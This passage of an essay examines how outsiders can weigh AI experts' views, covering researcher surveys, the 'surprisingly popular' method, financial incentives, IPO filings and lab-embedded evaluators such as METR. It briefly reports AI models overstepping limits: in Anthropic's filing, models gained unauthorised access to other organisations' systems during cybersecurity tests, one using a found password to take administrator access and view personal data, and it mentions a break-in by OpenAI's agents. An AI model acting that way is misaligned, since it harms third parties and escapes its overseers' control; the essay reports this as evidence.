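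Twitter is a plausible way that prominent voices could have distorted researchers' beliefs about what their colleagues think. Of the respondents, 18% routinely posted there about their field, another 58% followed the field there, and 37% had heard of the survey through it. The survey did not measure whose posts or talks each person had seen, so it cannot show that exposure to prominent voices caused the errors in respondents' predictions of their colleagues' views. Comparing the predictions of regular Twitter users with those of the 21% who rarely or never used it for research would be a partial test.

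In Michael and colleagues' survey, respondents predicted that 71% of their colleagues would expect NLP to do more good than harm in future, but 87% did. Michael and colleagues suggested that pessimists might be overrepresented in public debate. Pessimists about NLP's effects and enthusiasts for scale may both have been vocal in 2022, but this explanation is too flexible without a way to test it. Almost any gap between predicted and actual opinion can be explained by finding vocal people on the side whose support was overestimated.

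### What happened next

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five months after the survey closed. Iz Beltagy, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, told Quanta Magazine that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the time of the survey, had dismissed what he called the "completely crazy side" that expected scaling to lead to general intelligence. Some researchers had to abandon whole lines of work. *First Tragedy, then Parse*, by Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, described an "existential crisis" among their peers.

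The minority who were confident in scale anticipated this progress better than the majority who doubted it, so even an accurate poll would have been a worse guide to the next few years than the minority's view. The same was true in computer vision a decade earlier.

But the 17% have not been proved right, because nobody has tested the statement they accepted. The statement was that scaled-up versions of "established existing techniques", with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Developers did not simply enlarge the models of 2022. In the published version of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) noted that more training data had improved performance, but that the best models also used new techniques such as Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to train a model. Reasoning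 models have since changed the methods further. In the AAAI's later survey, many members still doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI.

Researchers could reject such an extreme claim and still expect a lot from scale. In the same survey, 57% called recent large-scale models significant steps towards AGI, so many respondents must have thought that scaling would achieve a great deal without solving everything. The doubters were less accurate about the general direction of the field than about the exact statement they were asked to judge.

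### The surprisingly popular answer

Asking people what they think others believe can also help to find the truth when most people are wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking everyone for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more common than people predicted.

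Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city in the state. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they know that many people will get it wrong. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than its actual share, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

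The general argument needs only a little algebra. Suppose that a share *T* of people would accept a claim if it were true, and a smaller share *F* would accept it if it were false. Everyone knows both shares but not whether the claim is true. Someone who gives it a probability of *q* will predict:

Predicted agreement = *qT* + (1 − *q*)*F*

Let *T* be the share of people who would agree with a claim if it were true, and *F* the smaller share who would agree if it were false. Anyone who isn't completely certain whether the claim is true will predict a level of agreement between *F* and *T*, so the average prediction also lies between them. Actual agreement is therefore above the average prediction if the claim is true and below it if the claim is false. In an illustration by Prelec and colleagues, 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes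 although it is not. Predictions then lie between 60% and 90%, and the majority is wrong because actual agreement, at 60%, is below the average prediction.

On 490 test questions about topics such as state capitals, skin lesions and artwork prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals, where it did best, but by only 14% on general knowledge questions.

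On the scaling claim, respondents predicted that 47% would agree, but only 17% did. Disagreement was therefore surprisingly popular, so the method rejects the claim, as a simple majority vote would. The method matters more for the statement about linguistic structure, on which opinion was evenly split. Respondents predicted only 38% agreement, so the method breaks the tie in favour of those who thought such structure would be necessary.

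The claim that at least one important problem will need linguistic structure doesn't look promising so far. Language models since 2022 have mostly been transformers, and the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick recalled in Quanta Magazine that one of the transformer's inventors had presented the design as owing nothing to insights from language. But the claim requires only one such problem, so the success of these models on other problems cannot refute it.

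### When the method fails

The scaling figures don't fit the model behind the method well. If the claim is false, *F* is 17%, and the average prediction of 47% must be a weighted average of 17% and *T*. If respondents gave the claim a probability of 50% on average, a high estimate given that 83% of them rejected it, *T* would have to be 77%. If the average probability were 40%, *T* would be 92%, and below about 36% no possible value of *T* would fit. Respondents would therefore have had to believe that, if scaling were eventually going to work, the great majority of their colleagues would already have accepted it in 2022. More likely, many of them misjudged their colleagues, in which case the gap contains little hidden knowledge about scaling.

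Loud voices could therefore lead the method to the wrong answer. Suppose a few famous researchers warn about extinction so often that practitioners overestimate how many colleagues agree. The view will then be less popular than predicted, and the method will reject it whether or not the warnings are right. It would also accept a false view if its supporters kept so quiet that people underestimated their number. People who have no idea what others think do less harm. If they all predict an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is just the majority's answer.

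Prelec and colleagues also warned that the method can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have. That answer may be wrong if the evidence is misleading, and much of the relevant evidence about scaling did not exist in 2022. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021) developed a more general method that also uses predictions about other people's beliefs, but they say its assumptions would not suit a population that gets its information from the same few unreliable news sources.

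The method has done worse at predicting future events than at identifying facts that somebody already knows. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested it on American football games, the 2018 midterm elections and basketball games. When all 205 students predicted football games, the method was right 51.4% of the time, against 53.9% for a majority vote. Among the students who had scored best on a test of football knowledge, it did slightly better than the vote, at 60.2% against 59.0%. In the elections, it also helped a little among people who did well on a political quiz, but among those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable it was right in 71.8% of races, against 77.3% for a majority vote. Forecasts from the statistics website FiveThirtyEight beat the method in all three studies.

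An outsider who wants to use the method on AI would therefore need people whose knowledge of the question has been tested, and some reason to think their predictions of what their colleagues think reflect more than publicity. It is hard to be sure of either for long-range questions about AI.

### Later surveys

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 NLP survey since ChatGPT's release, or to have asked a broad sample of AI researchers what they think their colleagues believe. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) lists earlier surveys of the NLP community and describes only the 2022 one as covering researchers' beliefs in general. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel to predict how members will vote on AI progress in future, but that is different from asking what they believe now. Two smaller surveys of specialists come closer.

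Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 AI alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Most did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly predicted that their colleagues did. They also overestimated how many colleagues saw alignment work as incompatible with work on making AI more capable. But they accurately predicted which lines of research their colleagues found promising, perhaps because researchers show their priorities in the projects they choose, while their beliefs about AGI are harder to observe. Almost all respondents found the survey through a post on the online forum LessWrong, so their answers may not represent alignment researchers in general.

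Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They asked each expert how likely it was that computer systems with subjective experience would exist by 2040, and what the median answer would be in the expert's own professional group. The 18 specialists in AI research and policy predicted a median of 32% on average, but their actual median was 50%. Philosophers and other academics were almost exactly right about their own group. The seven professional forecasters predicted about 30%, but their actual median was 15%.

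AI specialists may have kept such views to themselves because they feared colleagues' reactions, which would make the views seem rarer than they were. Caviola and Saad mention this possibility, but they also suggest that people who take digital minds seriously may have been more willing to take part. In that case, the specialists could have been right about their profession and wrong only about the 18 who answered.

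## How incentives change what experts say

An expert's public statements about AI may differ from her private beliefs because she fears what colleagues will think, but also because employers, investors, donors and audiences reward some statements and punish others. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who has a political or financial stake in the technology they assess. But almost everyone who knows much about AI has some stake in it, so an outsider who ignored them all would have few experts left. It is more useful to ask how, and how much, a stake changes what people say.

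### Four effects of an incentive

Incentives can lead experts to say things they don't believe, keep quiet about things they do believe, come to believe what benefits them, or study some questions and neglect others. A confidential survey may reveal beliefs that experts hide or misstate in public, but it can't correct beliefs they sincerely hold because of incentives or answer questions that nobody has studied.

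Insincerity is the hardest of these to prove, because outsiders can't see private beliefs and have to compare people's words with their actions. Elon Musk set up his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023 and signed the pause letter later that month. He may have wanted to slow his rivals, or he may have wanted a pause and expected not to get one. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises accusations that Anthropic lobbied against independent regulators and whistleblower protections while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. A company can favour oversight and still dislike a particular bill, so this evidence is also only suggestive.

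The evidence for silence is much firmer, because some of it comes from written contracts, which a later part of this section describes.

The best evidence that people come to believe what benefits them comes from outside AI. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident and randomly assigned them to be plaintiff or defendant. Each person predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. Plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants did. When people learned their roles before reading the documents, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Participants seem to have sincerely read the same evidence in their own favour. Staff at frontier labs may do the same with evidence about AI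 progress, but they could also be more optimistic than academics because the labs hire people who already expect rapid progress.

Incentives can also affect what researchers study. In 2022 Abeba Birhane and colleagues published an analysis of 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences. Only 15% explained how the work met a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential for harm. The share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% ten years later. But these figures don't show that company money led researchers to neglect harm, since the papers without company authors hardly discussed it either.

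### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have studied sponsorship for decades, and they can compare large numbers of similar trials. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined the results of 75 papers on the subject for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely to report favourable results, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions, if the manufacturer had paid for them. The usual flaws in trial design did not explain the difference.

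Much of the bias may come from what companies leave out. Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator with the versions published in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and companies published 37 of them. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared to have succeeded, while the regulator considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

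These percentages do not apply to AI. Drug companies may choose to sponsor more promising drugs, which would explain some of the gap between their studies and others. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, and no trial can measure the chance that AI causes extinction. Most importantly, a drug company nearly always wants its product to look safe, while an AI company may benefit if its product looks powerful enough to be dangerous. Still, the medical studies show that financial interests can distort a body of published research even when most of the individual studies are sound.

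### What each group has to gain

Executives of frontier labs need investors to expect rapid progress. In Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a startup founder said that the labs must raise another $20 billion every year and manage investors' expectations to get it. But 12 of the 25 interviewees thought that labs might keep their best research models to themselves to preserve a competitive advantage. Executives therefore have reason to boast about progress in general while revealing little about their strongest systems.

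Their incentives to talk about danger are less clear. A warning can make a product sound powerful and its maker responsible, and it may encourage regulation that smaller rivals can't afford to comply with. But it can also harm the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could bring it extra scrutiny and "disproportionate regulatory action". The company had already fallen out with the American government that year after refusing to let the armed forces use its models for all lawful purposes.

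Employees who own shares in a frontier lab become richer if investors expect fast progress and may lose money if governments slow it down. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were asking for something that could cost them money. But Anthropic's chief executive also signed, so engineers there had little reason to fear that signing would annoy management. There seems to be no study of whether employees with more shares hold different views about AI.

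Academics compete for grants, students and reputation. Some rely on AI companies for funding, computing power or a future job, which gives them a reason not to offend the industry. Others have spent years on methods that would matter less if building larger models were enough, so they would gain if that approach stalled. In the London survey, about 5.1% of answers to the question about researchers' greatest worry were about hype, a larger share than were about existential risk. That worry is reasonable, but university researchers who see money and students leave for companies also have a professional interest in deflating hype.

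Many AI safety organisations depend on a small number of donors who were already worried about AI. If such an organisation concluded that the danger was small, it might have to close, so its staff have a reason to keep finding danger. A donor may also have a financial interest in an AI company. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and in 2021 he led the first large investment in Anthropic.

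Critics who make a living from books, newsletters or talks have to keep their audience. Those who expect disaster and those who call AI overhyped may both lose readers by moving towards the middle. This may discourage critics from changing their minds in public, though one who has never done so may simply have been right all along. As with academics and safety organisations, the argument that incentives affect what these critics say rests mostly on what they stand to gain, not on measured changes in their statements.

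### How much a motive weakens a statement

A speaker with a motive to make a claim is more likely to make it whether or not it is true, so her statement is weaker evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will soon be able to do most office work, and an executive whose company sells such AI announces that it will. Suppose also that she would say this with a probability of 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying the outsider's initial odds of 0.25 (a 20% probability) by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, which raises the probability to 0.375/1.375, or about 27%.

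An employee's statement is stronger evidence when she will lose money or her job for making it. Suppose she would make it with a probability of 0.5 if it were true but only 0.05 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so her statement raises the probability that it is true from 20% to 71%.

| What the outsider observes | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
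|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a claim that benefits her | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| She has the same motive but does not make the claim | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Someone makes a claim against her interest | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% |
| She could have made that claim but says nothing | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 12% |
| A contract forbids the claim and she says nothing | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 19% |

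The probabilities are invented, but they show why a motive does not refute a claim. The executive's statement still raised the outsider's belief a little. If she would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, the probability would have stayed at 20%. It could fall only if she were more likely to make the claim when it was false, and a financial motive alone gives no reason to think so. The second row applies when, for example, a company that usually announces every success doesn't mention how its model did on a famous test, in which case the model probably did badly.

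The 71% figure also depends on the speaker's judgement. A person who gives up her job to issue a warning has shown that she is sincere, but she may still be wrong. If alarmed employees often misread what they see, the 0.05 in the table should be much higher.

Outsiders also don't hear about the people who could have spoken out but didn't. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning in public alarm even if the alarm is unfounded. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will resign is 63%. A resignation is therefore at most 1/0.63, or about 1.6, times as likely if the alarm is justified as if it is unfounded, so news of one can raise a 20% belief that the alarm is justified to no more than 28%. Outsiders can learn more from how many people resign, and what exactly they report, than from the fact that somebody resigned.

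### Silence, departures and dismissals

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. Outsiders who noticed that former employees rarely complained could not have known that many were under contract not to. Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released most former employees from the promise. Two months later Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them.

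Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had refused to sign. He believed that this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. He kept them because OpenAI changed its policy, but he could not have known that it would when he refused. Shortly afterwards, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Six of them signed anonymously, including all the signatories who still worked at OpenAI.

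Other departures involve less sacrifice than they seem to. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, but he was 75 and already famous. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic about ten weeks before its shares began trading, though people who resign usually keep the shares they have already earned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, although he considered the risk from current models low. Hubinger kept his job, and he was hardly defying his employer. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put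 the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is harder to interpret. The Associated Press gives both accounts in Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

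The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had itself brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material.

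The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can have good reasons to protect confidential information, but it can also use confidentiality rules to get rid of people who embarrass it. The researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke may decide to say less to outsiders. This effect is plausible but unproven, since nobody has published a measurement of whether staff became quieter.

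Anonymous interviews avoid some of these pressures. Field and colleagues kept their participants anonymous and let them check their quotations before publication. Even so, only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, including seven current and four former frontier lab researchers. Anonymity also can't remove the influence of owning shares on what someone sincerely believes.

### What companies tell investors

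An outsider can also compare what executives tell journalists with what their companies tell investors. When a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement that describes its business and risks. If the filing misstates or omits an important fact, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. An executive who exaggerates in an interview runs a much smaller legal risk.

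Lawyers therefore control the wording closely. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement that it had submitted a confidential draft was two short paragraphs long, and part of it explained that this was not an offer to sell shares. In the full statement, which became public on 26 October, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and, according to Nolan, acknowledged that people within the company shared this concern.

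Amodei had been more dramatic in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as a warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-scale damage unless people acted quickly and wisely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot" so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company.

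This difference could mean that Amodei exaggerates in his essays or that his lawyers played the danger down for investors. The lawyers also had to consider what staff had already said in public. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, pointed out that if Anthropic understated the risk, public statements by its head of alignment science would contradict it.

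A risk's presence on the list is weak evidence of danger, because lawyers have more to fear from leaving a risk out than from adding one that never happens. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's and 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Few people think quantum computers will end civilisation, so a long list of risks is not in itself a sign of unusual danger.

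The specific facts in a filing are better evidence than its general warnings. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident, and it may be punished for presenting a real one as hypothetical. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle charges that it had described the misuse of its users' data as only a possibility when it knew the misuse had already happened.

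Liability does much less to make forecasts of extinction accurate, because such forecasts are opinions and courts seldom penalise a company for a sincere opinion that had some basis. The State of AI also notes that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial. The risk section exists to protect people who buy shares, and Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that it contains little about the risks to everyone else. A reader can therefore learn much from the filing about what Anthropic's models have done, but very little about how likely they are to cause a catastrophe.

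### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI companies warn of catastrophe because it makes their products sound impressive. Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at MIT Technology Review, made a version of this argument when Anthropic filed to go public. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he called the company's messaging a master class in "narrative capture". One of his examples was a speech in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told economists and bankers that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips its makers' abilities, had already begun. In Guancha's (2026) Chinese translation of the article, Heaven argues that Anthropic presents its technology as mysterious and dangerous and itself as the only company that can be trusted to control it, and he sarcastically suggests that any investor would want to be part of that.

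Danger attracts attention. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that now looks primitive, because people might misuse it. The decision probably brought the company far more publicity than the model alone would have. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

But warnings about AI are older than the AI companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and Field and colleagues trace the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI, to I. J. Good in 1966. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped to launch OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. So companies didn't invent the warning to sell a product. They could still be repeating it because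 it is useful to them, so its age is better evidence of where the idea came from than of why an executive mentions it to investors.

The people who gave something up are better evidence against the argument that warnings of extinction are marketing. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth, and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio don't need to sell language models. Companies also don't seem to need such warnings to raise money for AI. Meta has spent enormous sums on AI while its best-known scientist, Yann LeCun, was dismissing the danger.

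If companies talked about extinction mainly to attract investors, Anthropic would probably also emphasise it in a document written for investors. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic instead played the risk down in its filing. It did invite buyers to think of their shares as a part in one of the great moments in human history, so it seems to have thought that AI's importance would appeal to them more than its danger.

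The marketing argument is therefore a good reason to give less weight to a company's claim that it can be trusted with dangerous technology, because that claim benefits the company whether or not it is true. Amodei replied to one critic that Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier raises the standard for the others. He may be right, but as Anthropic's CEO he also has an incentive to say so.

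The argument is a much weaker reason to dismiss the danger itself. An outsider who ignored every warning from an AI company would still have the 5% median from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and most of the survey's respondents probably had no frontier lab to promote.

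## Why frontier lab researchers and academics disagree

Money is only one reason why people at frontier labs and universities might see AI differently. Lab staff may know things that academics don't, they may have expected rapid progress before a lab hired them, or they may have picked up the views of the people they work with. Their opinions deserve extra weight if they are more confident because of results they can't publish, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if labs mostly hire people who already expect rapid progress.

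### The 25 interviews

The most detailed evidence on the split comes from 25 interviews about automating AI research, which Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025 after inviting 182 people. Seven participants had written papers on subjects such as intelligence explosions, and eight came from workshops at two leading conferences. The other ten were recommended by earlier participants or were contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Nine of the 25 were academics, seven worked at frontier labs and four used to work at one.

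In 17 interviews, most researchers agreed about the first steps toward automating research. They described AI that would help people write code, then take over parts of a research project and eventually run whole projects. They disagreed about how clear the path was. Most current lab researchers thought steady improvement would be enough. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that only new ideas could remove. The former lab researchers had mixed views.

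Some people did not fit the pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab researcher expected gradual change rather than a sudden leap. A PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field's direction, but expected AI to find ways to train models much more efficiently within a year or two. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could eventually improve itself.

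Lab researchers explained the split mainly by what they had seen. A former lab employee said that people inside remembered old arguments against rapid progress that "just turned out to be false". Another lab researcher thought academics were less well informed than many politicians. Sceptics replied that labs answer to investors rather than peer reviewers, so they have a reason to exaggerate. But participants also criticised their own side. A professor called scepticism a cultural habit in universities, where people who don't criticise seem uninformed, and lab staff said "deep believers" often leave universities to join labs.

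These interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Severin Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and academics who had never thought about automated research were unlikely to be included. With only seven current lab researchers and nine academics, two or three different answers could have weakened the pattern considerably. Field alone developed the categories for analysing the transcripts, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed with him. The AI model Claude then sorted participants into the positions shown in the charts, including the chart on how clear the path was. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the labs in the study. That doesn't show that Claude sorted anyone wrongly, but a second human reader would have been a useful check.

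### How much employers matter in larger surveys

Larger surveys have found smaller differences between sectors. In the London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. They also named jobs as their greatest worry slightly more often (9% against 7%), and almost none named the environment, compared with 2% of university researchers. But 43% of company researchers and 47% of academics thought AI companies should need explicit permission from creators to train models on their work. Similar shares in each sector thought that most people don't understand AI's risks and that computer scientists understand them best.

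Hype was the greatest worry of 7% of company researchers and 4% of university researchers. This was the most surprising difference, because academics have a professional interest in deflating hype and might be expected to worry about it more. Perhaps company researchers hear more exaggerated promises and have to help keep them, although the survey included no question about this. The hype category also included people who thought that others exaggerated AI's dangers, so researchers who worried most about hype were not necessarily more or less skeptical of the technology than their colleagues.

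Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap on hype. O'Donovan and colleagues compared 51 categories of worry across five characteristics, such as gender and sector. That allows up to 255 comparisons, of which about 13 would pass their 5% threshold by luck. But a gap as large as the one on hype would arise by luck only about once in 50,000 comparisons, so it would be surprising even among 255. The smaller gap on jobs is more likely to be due to chance. Most companies are not frontier labs, so these figures are weak evidence about the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic.

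In the Pew Research Center's survey, AI experts at universities and those at private companies differed more over whom to trust. About 60% of the university experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with about 39% of the company experts. People who distrust the companies could still agree with them about what AI will be able to do.

Experts' forecasts seem to depend very little on where they work. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* covers 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff from frontier labs. Differences between these groups were small and rarely statistically significant, although modest differences could go undetected in groups of this size. The leaders of frontier labs expect much faster progress than the panel does, so a reader who takes a chief executive's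 forecast as typical of industry may greatly overestimate how much industry and universities disagree.

The interview and panel findings may both be right, because the questions covered different subjects. The panel's questions were about subjects such as electricity use, drug discovery and AI companions, where lab staff have no special advantage. The interviews were about automating AI research, which lab staff can observe directly at work.

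### What would tell the explanations apart

Private information, selective hiring, workplace culture and incentives can all make lab staff more confident than academics. These explanations imply different outcomes when someone changes jobs or sees new evidence.

| Explanation | A researcher joins a lab | A sceptical outsider sees the lab's evidence | A researcher leaves the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
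| Private information | She changes her mind after seeing unreleased results | He moves towards the lab's view | She keeps her view until her knowledge is out of date |
| Selective hiring | She already agreed with her new colleagues | He remains sceptical | She keeps her view |
| Workplace culture | She drifts towards her colleagues' views, whatever results she sees | He remains sceptical unless he stays for a long time | She drifts towards the views of her next colleagues |
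| Incentives | She becomes more optimistic once she owns shares | He remains sceptical | She becomes less optimistic after selling her shares |

The best study of this disagreement would ask researchers for forecasts before they applied to labs, and again a few years later. It would compare those who joined with those who turned down an offer, and staff who could use the newest models with staff who couldn't. Nobody seems to have published such a study, so the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

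### Private information

Some outsiders have now seen part of what lab staff see. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data or details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

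*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR studied data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

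METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, which was a broader right than it had under the October arrangement. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Academics therefore learned that strong evidence existed and what METR concluded from it, but they could not check METR's reasoning.

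The assessment gives some support to the private information explanation. Lab staff had relevant evidence that academics lacked, and people without Anthropic shares concluded from it that research had sped up. The assessment also fits the lab researchers' expectation in 2025 that steady improvement would let AI do much of the work of research. But speeding up human researchers is a smaller achievement than replacing them, and much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

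METR's staff were also not typical sceptics. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to hold it to account, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. If METR's researchers already expected AI to speed up research, their conclusion is a poor test of whether the same evidence would persuade a sceptical academic. A better test would be to have several sceptical academics record their forecasts before and after examining the evidence.

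Even with inside access, METR did not agree with everything Anthropic said. In May 2026, after reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, METR (2026) expected the company to change the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning, which left it somewhat less reassured than the company.

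OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each assess an agreed part of its work and publish their own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few months could matter a great deal, since the models may be obsolete by the time academics read about them.

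### Selective hiring

Hiring alone can create a large gap in opinion between labs and universities, even if nobody changes their mind, learns anything secret or says something they don't believe. Suppose that 30% of AI researchers expect AI to automate their work soon, and that these researchers are four times as likely as the rest to join a lab. If a fifth of the field joins one, about 63% of lab staff will hold this view, compared with 22% of the researchers who remain in universities.

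In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled how money can shift a whole field in the same way. In their model, scientists honestly test a drug but use different methods, some of which make it look better than it is. A company funds the scientists whose methods favour its product, so they can run more studies and produce more of the published evidence. New scientists copy the methods of productive ones, and in time most of the field may reach the wrong conclusion, although the company has not corrupted anyone.

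A simplified example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a field is split evenly between two methods, and company money lets users of one method publish three times as many papers as users of the other. They will write 75% of the papers. If the next generation chooses methods in proportion to the papers it reads, 75% of it will use the funded method. With the same funding advantage, that share rises to 90% in the following generation and 96% in the one after.

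Holman and Bruner had a real case in mind. Some people have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and drug companies supported researchers who tested whether drugs suppressed these heartbeats. The drugs did, so many doctors assumed that they saved lives. When researchers counted deaths in a large trial in the late 1980s, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo.

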